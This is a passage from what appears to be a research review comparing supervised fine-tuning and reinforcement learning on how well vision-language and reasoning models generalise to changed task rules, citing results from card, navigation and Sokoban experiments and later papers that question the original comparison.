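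The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, then gave copies of it either more SFT or reinforcement learning with PPO, using the same amount of computing. A program checked the answers, so the reward contained no learned errors. Each task had one version in text and another with images:

| Test under the new rule | Before further training | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
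|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card results are the share of games solved, while the navigation results are the share of steps that were correct. If mistakes were independent, a model that gets 91.8% of steps right would complete a ten-step route without a mistake only about 43% of the time.

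The largest effect in the table is the damage from SFT. In text navigation, the model could already use relative directions most of the time, and further cloning almost eliminated this ability. Reinforcement learning improved performance by much less than SFT reduced it. After reinforcement learning, the model still failed the card game about 85% of the time, so the title's claim that reinforcement learning "generalizes" is overstated for this task.

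Neither kind of training required the model to read the rule, because the rule was the same in every prompt. A model that always counted a king as 10 could fit every demonstration and earn full reward. CoinRun has the same ambiguity. Reinforcement learning may have done less harm because it reinforces answers the model already produces and so changes the model less, but this is conjecture.

The advantage also depended on how many times the model could revise its answer after feedback from the checker during reinforcement learning. With up to ten checks per game, success under the new card rule rose by about 6 percentage points, but with a single check it rose by only 0.5. Reinforcement learning also needed some SFT first, because the base model's answers were too unstructured for the checker to use. But when it started from a model with too much SFT, reinforcement learning could not restore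 performance under the new rule.

Chu and colleagues also changed how the tasks looked between training and testing, for example from black cards to red ones. Success rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with reinforcement learning and fell to 13.7% with SFT. The rule stayed the same in these tests, so they measure visual robustness rather than specification following.

### Giving supervised fine-tuning better data

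In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin (2025) tested whether fixed prompts caused the failure by varying the prompts in General Points and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Models trained on one instruction template kept using the meanings they had learned, even when a new prompt changed them. Models trained on varied prompts generalised strongly to unseen instructions and performed no worse on familiar ones. This is the best evidence in this group that cloned policies can learn to follow a changed specification, and it is consistent with the robot experiments in which a few demonstrations of alternative tasks reduced reliance on a shortcut.

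Lin also tested harder problems, such as larger Sokoban grids and games with five cards. Including worked reasoning in the training answers helped on these problems, and combining it with varied prompts matched or surpassed reinforcement learning. However, the harder problems mainly test skill, because a model can interpret the rule correctly and still fail to find a solution.

Other work questions the setup of the original comparisons. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues trained without long worked reasoning and another influential study trained relatively briefly. Many comparisons also measure whether fine-tuning preserves old abilities, as the text navigation test mostly did, rather than whether it teaches new ones that generalise.

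*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a paper on vision-language models, still accepts the original finding that reinforcement learning generalises better, but looks for the cause in the training data. It proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the gap, and notes that SFT on answers from a stronger model can match or beat reinforcement learning in some cases.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found that the amount of data also matters. Reinforcement learning generates many attempts at each problem, so it trains on far more data than SFT does with a small set of demonstrations. When they gave SFT as many correct attempts as reinforcement learning had used, its generalisation improved greatly. When they matched the total number of attempts, including failed ones, SFT generalised as well as reinforcement learning, and it did better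 than reinforcement learning when its data came from a carefully mixed set of sources.

Hou and colleagues studied reasoning in Qwen models, so their result concerns problem-solving ability more than how well a model follows a changed instruction. Imitating correct attempts also still requires a reward, because a person or program must first identify which attempts are correct. The checker then selects the training data instead of guiding the optimiser.
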